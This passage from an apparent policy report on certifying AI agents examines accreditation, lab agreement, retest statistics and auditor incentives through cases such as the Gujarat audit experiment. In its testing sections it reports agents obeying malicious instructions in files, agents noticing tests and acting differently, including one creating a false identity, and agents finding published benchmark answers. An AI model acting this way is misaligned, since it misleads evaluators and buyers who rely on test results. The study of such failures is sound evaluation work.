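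Alternatively, AIUC could keep only the rules and let accredited certifiers such as BSI do the testing and issue the certificates. This would separate the roles more cleanly, but it would take away much of AIUC's business. Several certifiers would also compete for the same vendors, and some might do so by being easier to satisfy. For a field this young, the first route looks more realistic, because AIUC has the testing experience and accreditation bodies would have only one new certifier to learn about.

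AIUC could take a smaller step straight away by making outside accreditation compulsory for its auditors. The Aluminium Stewardship Initiative's *Auditors and Specialists* describes a scheme owner that approves its own auditors but builds on recognised standards, including accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021 for certifiers of management systems. Somebody outside the scheme has then already checked that the firm can run an audit, and the scheme owner adds the specialised knowledge. A similar requirement would be easy for AIUC to introduce, since Schellman and Sensiba already have such an accreditation. It would still leave AIUC's own tests unexamined, and whether another laboratory would get the same results from them is a separate problem.

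### The fire at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. Many could not get out because the windows were barred and exits were locked or blocked. About three weeks earlier the factory had received a certificate for SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety.

The certifier was RINA, an Italian company founded in 1861 to classify ships. A Pakistani partner firm had done the audit on its behalf. An accreditation body, Social Accountability Accreditation Services, had authorised RINA to issue SA8000 certificates. The standard's owner, the American non-profit Social Accountability International, had set up that body as an internal department and later made it a separate organisation.

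In 2020 a Pakistani court found that the fire was arson and sentenced two men to death. RINA has denied responsibility. No auditor could have predicted the attack, but emergency exits have to work however a fire starts, and checking them doesn't require rare expertise.

RINA's case resembles AIUC-1 in where the certifier got its authority. Like AIUC's auditors, RINA was an established company with accreditations in other fields, but those accreditations did not cover its SA8000 work. The main check on that work came from a body that had grown out of the SA8000 scheme and depended on its success. If such a body suspends a large certifier, it damages the scheme that supports it.

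AIUC-1 is more exposed than SA8000 because AIUC sets the rules, accredits the auditors and issues the certificates itself, and also provides insurance. By 2012 the owner of SA8000 had divided the first three tasks among three organisations. But AIUC-1 is better protected in its testing. AIUC's testers can attempt a fraudulent refund thousands of times and try again three months later, whereas an SA8000 auditor visits for a few days and cannot start a fire to test a factory's safety. If AIUC bears a real share of the losses, it also has a financial reason to be careful that nobody in the SA8000 chain had.

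The fire does not prove that an accreditation body from outside the scheme would have done better. UKAS had no such tie to the certifier of the Grenfell cladding and was still too trusting. An outside body would have less to lose than AIUC by rejecting a popular auditor, but its assessors would still need to check that someone had actually tested the agents.

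## Whether two laboratories would reach the same verdict on an agent

An agent that passes AIUC's tests might fail at another laboratory, even if both do their work properly. Accreditation rests on the assumption that this seldom happens, because a buyer who accepts a report from any accredited laboratory expects that the others would have reached much the same result. That is reasonable for most physical tests, since laboratories have long compared their results and investigated the differences, but they have barely begun to do this for agents.

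### How laboratories find out whether they agree

Testing and calibration laboratories work to ISO/IEC 17025. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Summary on ISO/IEC 17025*, which covers the 2005 edition, lists method validation, traceability and an estimate of uncertainty as the standard's ways of ensuring good measurements. For example, a laboratory that measures lead in drinking water validates its method by analysing samples whose lead content it already knows and checking that the results are correct and repeatable. Traceability means that a chain of comparisons with more accurate instruments links the laboratory's own instruments to a national standard. The laboratory also states its uncertainty, so a result might read 9.6 micrograms per litre, plus or minus 0.8.

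Suppose the legal limit is 10 and the water measures 9.6. The laboratory's decision rule determines whether it passes. Under "simple acceptance", the laboratory ignores the measurement uncertainty and passes the water because 9.6 is below 10. TÜV Rheinland warns that under this rule the chance of a wrong verdict can reach 50% when a result lies at the limit. A stricter laboratory leaves a margin, called a guard band, and passes only readings below 9.2, so it would not pass the same water. Eurachem, a European network of analytical laboratories, says in its notice *ILAC publishes revision of ILAC Guidance on Conformity and Decision Rules* that ISO/IEC 17025 leaves the choice of rule open because no single rule suits every kind of test.

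A laboratory can do all this and still have a bias it doesn't know about. The standard therefore also requires it to compare its results with those of other laboratories, as TTBS's *EQA Requirements* (2024), from the standards bureau of Trinidad and Tobago, explains. The usual way is a proficiency test. A provider fills many bottles from one batch of water, checks that they are alike and sends them to laboratories that don't know the answer. It then commonly gives each laboratory a score:

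z = (laboratory's result − accepted value) / standard deviation allowed for the test.

If the accepted value in a proficiency test is 9.6, the allowed deviation is 0.4 and a laboratory reports 11.0, its score is the difference of 1.4 divided by 0.4, or 3.5. A laboratory that scores beyond 3 in either direction must normally find out what went wrong. The test checks whether the method gives the right answer, while an assessor at a witness audit can see whether staff follow the method. Accreditation bodies also examine the providers of these tests. UKAS, for example, accredits LGC Limited to ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for such providers.

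### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose a laboratory sends a refund agent 1,000 requests and the agent makes no unauthorised refund. The true failure rate need not be zero. If the agent fails at a rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. At a rate of 0.3%, that chance is

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

The laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. An agent at that rate would make 3,000 unauthorised refunds in a million tasks. When no trial fails, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a laboratory would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to show a rate below 1 in 100,000.

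Even this ceiling holds only if the trials resemble the requests the agent will receive in use. Fraudsters try variations until one works, then reuse it and tell others, so their requests are not a random sample. A thousand failed attacks show that the agent resists attacks of those kinds, but the 0.3% ceiling does not apply to an attack the testers never thought of.

### How two faultless laboratories disagree

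Now suppose that a scheme passes an agent if it fails at most 3 of 200 trials, and that an agent's true failure rate is 2%. On average it will fail 4 trials, but the number varies by chance. Its probability of passing is

P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3) ≈ 0.018 + 0.072 + 0.146 + 0.196 ≈ 43%.

If two laboratories test the same agent independently, the probability that one passes it and the other fails it is 2 × 0.43 × 0.57, or about 49%. Disagreement is much less likely for agents that are clearly good or clearly bad.

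| True failure rate | Chance of passing | Chance that two laboratories disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% | 4% |
| 1% | 86% | 24% |
| 2% | 43% | 49% |
| 3% | 15% | 25% |
| 5% | 1% | 2% |

A vendor whose 2% agent fails at one laboratory can try a second and then a third, which gives it an 82% chance of getting at least one pass. The certificate will look the same as one earned at the first attempt, so a buyer should ask whether any other laboratory has tested the agent and what it found.

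More trials would reduce disagreement. With 2,000 trials and a limit of 30 failures, the two laboratories would disagree about the agent with a 2% failure rate only about 11% of the time. A guard band, which makes the pass limit stricter, would shift the disagreement to better agents. If the scheme kept to 200 trials and allowed no failures, the 2% agent would almost never pass, but the laboratories would disagree 46% of the time about the agent with a 0.5% failure rate.

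### Differences that more trials do not remove

These calculations assume that both laboratories measure the same thing. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools and turns its output into actions. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs such tests, reports that changing only the scaffold moved one model's score on a set of programming tasks by up to 11 points and another's by up to 15. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found a gap of up to 27 points for the same model on customer-service tasks, but it used only 15 tasks, so the gap could be due to chance.

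A laboratory that tests the vendor's finished agent, scaffold included, avoids much of this. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 benchmarks, which are published sets of test tasks. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between the systems compared, on a scale from 0 to 1:

reliability = real variation / (real variation + noise).

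The reliability of the rankings was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete agents, but only between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models, and even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the latter by no more than 0.1. A certificate for one vendor's agent is therefore weak evidence about another vendor's agent built on the same model. The high figures are for rankings, but a certificate depends on a fixed pass mark, so two laboratories may agree that one agent is better than another and still disagree about whether the worse one passes.

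Scores also differ between repeated runs of the same agent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Scores from identical set-ups varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even at a "temperature" of zero, the setting that should remove chance from a model's choice of words. One agent solved 34% of the tasks in an average run, but only 15.5% of the tasks in all of five attempts. The lower figure is more relevant to a business that has only one chance to handle each customer's refund correctly.

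The laboratory must then decide which trials count as failures. Programs that do this are called graders. A grader that reads only the conversation may accept an agent's report that it has booked a flight, but Anthropic points out that the real outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, a study from November 2026, gave the same 2,160 recorded runs to different graders. It found that the benchmark's own scoring and an AI model acting as judge agreed on only 56.2% of the runs, yet the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it assessed a run twice. A laboratory that checked its judge only by running it again would wrongly conclude that its method was sound.

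Suppose one laboratory's grader misses half of all failures. The agent that fails 2% of trials will appear to fail only 1% there and will pass the 200-trial test 86% of the time, compared with 43% at a laboratory that catches every failure. More trials would widen this gap. After 20,000 trials with the limit still at 1.5%, the first laboratory would almost always pass the agent and the second would almost always fail it.

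The choice of evidence can affect a verdict more than the choice of judges. *AgentStripes* (2026) describes a scheme in which a panel of judges rates an agent's maturity from a file of evidence. When both the file and the panel differed, the two ratings agreed on the agent's level in only 11 of 22 cases. When a new panel worked from the same file, they agreed in all eight cases. The second sample is small, but the result suggests that a scheme should standardise what evidence its auditors collect before it standardises how they weigh it.

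### What the government institutes found

The nearest thing to a proficiency test for agents is a series of joint exercises run by a network of government institutes, whose ten members include Britain, Singapore, Japan, the United States and the European Union. The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, in November 2024, which tested a single model. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes it as a proof of concept. The second, in February 2025, included tests of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving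 international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, in July 2025, dealt with agents, and the United States did not take part. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later published exercise.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the third exercise, covers two strands of work. In the first, two models acted as agents with simulated tools on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, all involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction, or the user had not made clear which of several people with the same name should receive the information.

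People marked each run as a pass or a fail, and two other models marked it separately. One model disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The models tended to be more lenient than the people. The people sometimes disagreed with one another too. For example, they found it hard to settle whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without making it anonymous. A laboratory cannot measure a failure rate precisely if its staff disagree about what counts as a failure.

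The second strand used hacking puzzles. The British, European and Australian institutes gave two models ten attempts at each puzzle and changed one setting at a time. To the researchers' surprise, rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect on success. Raising the temperature reduced success for only one model. These results suggest that some differences between laboratories may not matter much, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a standard method. But the researchers tested only two models and two variations of each kind, and the agents could often work around the missing tool.

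Chance had a larger effect. On the easier of the two sets of puzzles, one model solved 39 of the 79 on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did the same with 45. The researchers also found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files and failed connections, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. A laboratory that had corrected the name would have reported a higher score for the same agent.

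The institutes designed the exercise to learn about methods, not to show whether they would reach the same verdict. In the first strand, Singapore ran the main tests, once for each model and language, and the others helped to mark them. In the second, the institutes checked that their set-ups matched and then studied different settings. In a proficiency test, each institute would have tested the same agent and given its verdict before seeing the others' results.

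### What an update does to a certificate

Even if all the laboratories agree on an agent, nobody knows how far their findings still apply after the vendor updates it. According to the survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026), agents' results are highly sensitive to prompts, tool versions and changes in the environment, among other things. A change outside the vendor's control can therefore also make the findings out of date. If a payment company changes its refund tool to take amounts in cents, an agent that still sends amounts in euros will refund a hundredth of what it should.

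The model's supplier may also change something without the vendor noticing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guide to good practice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that a supplier's configuration changes can alter how a model behaves in ways that an overall score does not reveal. Differences of this kind can be large. Epoch AI cites one developer that found a 23-point gap on customer-service tasks between two ways of connecting to its own model.

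A sensible scheme would list the changes that require a new test before release, such as a different model, an extra tool or wider permissions. The laboratory could then run the same tasks on the old and new versions, so differences in task difficulty would not distort the comparison. But this depends on the vendor knowing about the change and reporting it, so the scheme also needs its own checks.

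How quickly those checks work depends on their size as well as their timing. Suppose an unreported update raises an agent's failure rate from 0.5% to 2%, and the scheme uses the 200-trial test. Each retest has a 57% chance of catching the change, so on average the agent will pass 0.43 / 0.57 ≈ 0.76 retests before it fails one. Under quarterly retests, which AIUC-1 requires, the average time to detection is

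1.5 + 0.76 × 3 ≈ 3.8 months.

| Type of check | Average wait for the next check | Average time until the change comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Annual test | 6 months | About 15 months |
| Quarterly retest | 6 weeks | Just under 4 months |
| Continuous monitoring, 1,000 requests a day | Almost none | A day or two, if someone recognises the failures |

An annual audit that examines only records might never catch the change. With 2,000 trials and a limit of 30 failures, each quarterly retest would have about a 94% chance of catching it, which would cut the average delay to about seven weeks. Frequent small tests can also fail honest vendors, since an agent whose failure rate stays at 0.5% has about a 7% chance of failing at least one of four 200-trial retests in a year.

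Monitoring is much faster because it uses all the agent's work. In this example, failures would rise from about 5 a day to 20. Even if customers reported only one failure in ten, the rise would become clear after about a week. But someone has to recognise each failure, and customers who receive too much money may not complain. Monitoring also finds a new attack only after a criminal has tried it, whereas a tester can try it first. The vendor usually holds the logs, so unless the certifier can read them directly, the monitoring is a first-party assessment. A good scheme would monitor continuously for sudden changes and use large, hostile retests to look for weaknesses that normal customers don't expose.

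### eClinicalWorks: software written for the test

Two laboratories can also agree and both be wrong. The American government used to pay doctors to adopt electronic health records if the software had a certificate. To get one, the software had to pass tests run by an accredited certifier that the health department had approved. eClinicalWorks, a large software vendor in Massachusetts, got a certificate for its software, and its customers claimed the payments.

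One requirement was that the software could use standardised drug codes. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the company typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into the software instead of programming it to retrieve any code from a complete database. The department also alleged that the software kept inaccurate records of what users did and, in some situations, did not reliably check for dangerous combinations of drugs.

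Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, sued eClinicalWorks on the government's behalf. In 2017 the company and some of its staff settled for $155 million, of which Delaney received about $30 million. The settlement also required five years of outside oversight of the company's software quality, but included no finding of liability. *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, argues that the complaint reads more like hyper-technical criticism of complex software than an account of fraud. That may be fair to some of the allegations, but it is hard to call typing in the answers a technical slip.

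If the allegations are true, the testing failed because the certifier used codes that the company could know in advance. A second accredited laboratory using the same 16 codes would have passed the software too. A better test would have taken almost no extra work. If the full database had held 10,000 codes, a single code chosen at random on the day would have exposed the trick 99.8% of the time.

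With AI agents, something similar can happen without anyone at the vendor intending it. Models can sometimes detect from the details of a task that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to report any signs of this, and warns that a model may have recognised a test even if its output never mentions one. So the vendor may sincerely believe that its agent passed, even though the agent might behave differently outside the laboratory.

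Recognising a test can make an agent look less safe as well as safer. In the third joint exercise, Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed to notice that it was in a simulation. In one, the agent created a false identity and used it to apply for an American social security number, while describing the task as an exercise. It might have refused if the request had looked real. Testers therefore cannot correct for this effect by subtracting a few points from every score.

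Agents can also look up the answers to a test. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, found that one agent's score on a set of programming tasks fell from 87.1% to 73.0% after testers restricted its access to the internet and the code's history, where it could find published solutions.

Testers can make their simulations more realistic, but secretly testing the live service would be a better check. It could also reveal a switch to a cheaper model. If the laboratory also sent the same kinds of requests openly, it could report the difference between the two failure rates. A buyer should worry about an agent that makes unauthorised refunds in 0.1% of open tests and 2% of secret ones, even if it passed the open test easily.

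### Why standard methods are still possible

Unlike with water, laboratories can in principle test exact copies of an agent, and they can repeat a test thousands of times without using up the sample. The high reliability that Hardy and colleagues found for complete agents suggests that existing tests measure something stable. Many of the other problems have known remedies, such as fixing the scaffold, recording every version and checking the grader against human verdicts.

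Institutes have started to write these remedies down. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, reported in February that its AI centre had released draft best practices for automated tests. The international network's guide followed in July. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a notice from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that the guide does not cover tests of agents, but that the network plans to pay particular attention to them in its next guidance. An earlier notice, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, says that the field has not yet settled on best practice for testing whole AI systems. Accreditation bodies would therefore struggle today to find a generally accepted method against which to examine a laboratory.

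Someone would also have to validate the test tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a widely used programming benchmark are broken. Such tasks would distort a laboratory's results, as contaminated sample bottles distort a measurement of lead. The audit also shows that these faults can be found if someone pays to look for them.

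For a proper proficiency test, the provider could then build a refund agent that obeys a hidden instruction in a random 2% of cases, and send identical copies to every laboratory. In 2,000 trials a laboratory should find about 40 failures, with a standard deviation of 6.3. A laboratory that reported only 15 would have a z score of −4.0, and would need to find out why its testers or graders missed so many. The provider would know the true failure rate because it had set it, whereas the accepted value for a water sample is usually itself a measurement.

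The hardest choice is how much to publish. If every laboratory uses the same public tasks, vendors can prepare for them, as eClinicalWorks allegedly did. If each laboratory writes its own secret tasks, some tests will be harder than others and the verdicts will differ. Drawing tasks at random from a shared secret collection would reduce both problems, but someone would have to guard the collection and replace any tasks that leaked.

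The first standard methods should probably cover narrow questions with clear answers, such as whether an agent issued a refund above its limit, which a laboratory can check in the payment records. People will keep disagreeing about harder questions, such as whether an agent was right to send a patient's data to a doctor. Accreditation bodies already limit each laboratory's scope to particular tests, so they could accredit a laboratory to count unauthorised refunds without endorsing its judgements about medical privacy.

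## Who pays the certifier, and what changes its behaviour

Even a laboratory with a sound method has to judge borderline results, and the vendor waiting for the verdict usually chose the laboratory and pays its fee. Most certifiers are in the same position. A vendor that expects trouble can ask several certifiers about their prices, timetables and treatment of incomplete evidence, then hire the most accommodating. Without being corrupt, an auditor who hopes to keep a client may accept a doubtful explanation or record a major fault as a minor one. The buyer would prefer a strict audit but has no contract with the certifier and never sees the audit file.

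Choosing the certifier and paying it create separate pressures. A vendor that may choose its certifier can shop around even if somebody else pays, while a vendor that pays a certifier chosen by somebody else cannot threaten to leave.

### When honesty pays

Suppose a certifier can earn an extra $200,000 a year by issuing lax certificates, and the accreditation body has a 10% chance of catching it each year, roughly the figure worked out earlier for five witness audits. If losing its accreditation would cost the certifier an amount L, honesty pays only when

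0.10 × L > $200,000, or L > $2 million.

Most of L is the future profit from accredited work. If the certifier discounts future money at 10% a year, a steady profit of $200,000 a year is worth about $2 million today. A certifier that earns more than that from honest work has a financial reason to stay honest, while one that earns less would gain by being lax.

The threshold rises quickly when supervision is weaker. With one witness audit a year, the chance of detection was 2%, which puts the threshold at $10 million. Detection also has to lead to a penalty. If the accreditation body withdraws accreditation in only one of every four cases it detects, the original $2 million threshold rises to $8 million. Owners who can close a disgraced firm and open another lose less than L. The calculation leaves out conscience and professional pride, which keep many auditors honest even when cheating would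 be profitable. It probably fits the managers who decide how many days an audit may take better than it fits the auditors.

### What lax certifiers do to a certificate

Laxity at some certifiers lowers the value of every certificate, because most buyers can't tell the certifiers apart. Suppose that 80% of the agents submitted for certification conform to the requirements. Strict certifiers pass every conforming agent and 10% of the rest. If all certifiers are strict, the probability that a certified agent conforms is

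0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 98%.

Now suppose that 30% of applicants go to lax certifiers, which pass everyone. The probability falls to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1)) ≈ 92%.

The share of certified agents that do not conform has risen from 2.4% to 8.5%. The calculation assumes that good and bad vendors are equally likely to use a lax certifier, although bad ones have much more reason to look for one.

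| Who uses the lax certifiers | Chance that a certified agent conforms |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 98% |
| 30% of applicants, good and bad alike | 92% |
| 30% of applicants, including every vendor whose agent does not conform | 80% |

In the last case, the certificate is worthless to a buyer who ignores the certifier's name, since 80% of the agents conformed before anybody certified them. A buyer who knows which certifiers are lax can learn a great deal, because all the agents that strict certifiers approve conform, compared with only a third of those that lax ones approve.

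### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to change auditors' behaviour comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visited three times a year and measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

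This system had formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost around $800, which suggests that some auditors never took the samples.

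The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
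- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These "back-checks" were unannounced and usually took place within a couple of weeks of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particles in chimney gases, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously clustered, with 73% in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

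Under the new system, such false reports fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at plants under the new rules. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so more training or a harder qualifying exam would not have solved the problem.

The plants responded by polluting less. A survey about six months after the last audits found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four economists' own research centre, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This was because the regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties for small breaches, but when a plant exceeded the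 limit more than tenfold, it usually threatened to close the plant or had its electricity cut off. Honest audits changed behaviour where somebody acted on the results. An honest report on an AI agent will likewise achieve little if buyers only ask whether the vendor has a certificate.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped at plants under the new system just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent back-check, presumably because they now expected more back-checks. Two years may be too short to show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually collude. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner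 equipment, and brought benefits of $7,300.

Gujarat adopted random assignment permanently in 2015. Software now matches auditors with plants, the plants pay a fixed price, and the new guidelines require checks on the auditors' accuracy, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that provide for random assignment nationwide but leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also do not require anyone to publish the audit reports, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique by two law students.

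### Auditors in supply chains

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 such audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Comparing audits of the same factory, they found that auditors reported 8% fewer violations (5.9 rather than 6.5) when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did. Audit teams also reported 4% fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before, even after the researchers allowed for factories' tendency to improve between audits.

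These effects are much smaller than the one in Gujarat. A likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid had less opportunity to look for an easier auditor. If so, letting factories choose their auditors does more damage than having them pay. But the study counted only reported violations and had nothing like Gujarat's back-checks, so it cannot show how many violations the auditors missed, regardless of who paid.

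The number of violations reported also varied with the auditors' training and the gender mix of the team. Each additional in-house training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, or about one more for every seven courses. Teams that included women reported 5% to 7% more violations than all-male teams. Unannounced visits found only slightly more violations than announced ones, and the difference could be due to chance. This is a reason not to rely on surprise alone, although surprise may matter more for AI agents, because a vendor can replace an agent's model the evening before an announced audit, while a factory cannot replace its building that quickly.

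### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for ratings, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings before and after S&P switched. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

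Thirty years later the agencies were rating complicated securities built from thousands of mortgages, and a few large issuers brought them much of the work. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2011) examined securities sold between 2004 and 2006 and concluded that large issuers received unduly favourable ratings. Investors demanded higher interest on large issuers' securities than on similarly rated ones from small issuers, and the large issuers' securities later fell further in price. According to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*, a US Senate report found that Moody's and S&P knew by 2006 that risky mortgages were failing in large numbers, yet kept giving good ratings to securities based on them for another six months.

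*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that Moody's downgraded 36,346 slices of such structured securities in 2007 and 2008, and that nearly a third of these had held its top rating, AAA. The agencies replied that hardly anyone had expected house prices to fall so far. That may explain many of the downgrades, but it does not easily explain why large issuers' securities did worse than small issuers', since the crash hit both.

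Selling other services to the same client adds to the conflict. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, found that Indian credit rating agencies gave higher ratings to companies that also bought other services from them. Certifiers of AI agents face a similar temptation if they also sell insurance or help with preparing for certification. Issuers continued to pay for their own ratings after the financial crisis, and Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform, had done little to change this.

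### The case for client payment

Letting the client pay has advantages, and some of the evidence comes from credit ratings. *The impact of issuer pay on corporate bond rating properties* studies the same change in payment as Jiang and colleagues and interprets it far more favourably. After an agency began to charge issuers, its ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those that investors paid for. The suggested reason is that issuers share unpublished information with an agency they have hired. *Are issuer paid ratings really better*, an investment newsletter, describes a 2023 study by Qin and Zhou with a similar result, in which S&P predicted more defaults with fewer false alarms than EJR, a smaller agency that investors pay. A comparison of two agencies is not conclusive, but access to information matters for AI agents too, because a vendor is more likely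 to open its code and logs to a certifier it has hired than to one working for its customers.

Having the users of a rating pay for it creates a different bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which people acting as raters gave a company higher ratings when an important client had bet on its success, and lower ones when the client had bet against it. The bias shrank when the company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating.

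A certifier's reputation can also outweigh the profit from a lax certificate. A firm whose honest business is worth $50 million would be foolish to risk it for $200,000 a year, even with a 2% chance of being caught. Repeat business helps if the certifier has many clients, because it can do without any one of them. Accreditation adds regular checks and gives the certifier something else valuable to lose. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

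People safely use many certified products, such as kettles, every day, but this is weaker evidence for the present system than it seems, because most manufacturers have their own reasons to make safe kettles. Similarly, in the earlier calculation, 80% of the agents conformed before any certifier saw them.

Reputation works best when people discover mistakes and can trace them to whoever made them. A corporate bond either defaults or doesn't, and rating agencies had rated such bonds for decades. Mortgage securities were newer and harder to judge, and a few issuers had a lot of bargaining power. AI agents are more like mortgage securities, because their certifiers are new and may depend on a few large vendors. A buyer who discovers that an agent issued a wrong refund may also not know whether to blame the model, the vendor, the buyer's own settings or the certifier.

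### Which remedies suit AI agents

The table compares six remedies and rates their value. The ratings are judgments, because nobody has tested the remedies in a controlled experiment on certifiers of AI agents.

| Remedy | Main cost | Who could introduce it | Likely value for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-checks | Repeating a share of the tests | Scheme owners, insurers, large buyers | High |
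| Assigned auditors | Vendors lose their choice | Scheme owners, regulators | High, if vendors cannot move to a laxer scheme |
| Pooled, fixed fees | Higher prices for some audits | Scheme owners, regulators | High with back-checks, low alone |
| Rotation | New auditors must learn the system | Certifiers, scheme owners | Low alone |
| Liability | Lawsuits and insurance premiums | Lawmakers, or buyers by contract | Moderate but slow |
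| Insurers as payers | Higher premiums | Insurers | Moderate, if they bear the losses |

Back-checks suit agents particularly well, provided the vendor has to keep an exact copy of the version the certifier tested. Suppose a certifier approves 500 agents a year, 10 of them unfit, and a second laboratory retests a random 5% of the 500. If a retest exposes an unfit agent half the time, the chance of exposing at least one is

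1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 22%.

The $2 million threshold for honesty would fall to about $900,000. Retesting 20% of the agents, as in Gujarat, would raise the chance to 65% and lower the threshold to about $300,000. If each retest costs $10,000, retesting 5% of the agents adds $500 to the average price of a certificate, and retesting 20% adds $2,000.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because honest laboratories often disagree about borderline agents and no certifier should lose its accreditation over one failed retest. A scheme would have to judge each certifier on its record over many agents, much as the Gujarat bonus depended on an auditor's average error.

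Auditors who are assigned to vendors don't win business by being known as lenient. AIUC could quickly start assigning auditors by lot, since its vendors already pick from a list of approved firms. The draw would have to include only firms that understand the type of agent, and each pairing would have to last several years so that auditors don't have to learn a new system every time. AIUC has a stake in the results, so someone without one should run the draw. A greater difficulty is that vendors who dislike the draw can move to a scheme without one. The law can prevent this, as the AI Act does for the few systems whose notified body the European Commission will pick.

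A pooled fee stops auditors from undercutting each other by doing less work. The flat fee in Gujarat had to be almost double the market price because the market price didn't cover the work. The steep discount that the Delve customer accepted was perhaps a sign that the auditor would leave out some of the work. A scheme could base its fees on the audit times required by ISO/IEC 42006. But a guaranteed fee alone would also pay auditors who do nothing, so the pool should fund back-checks as well.

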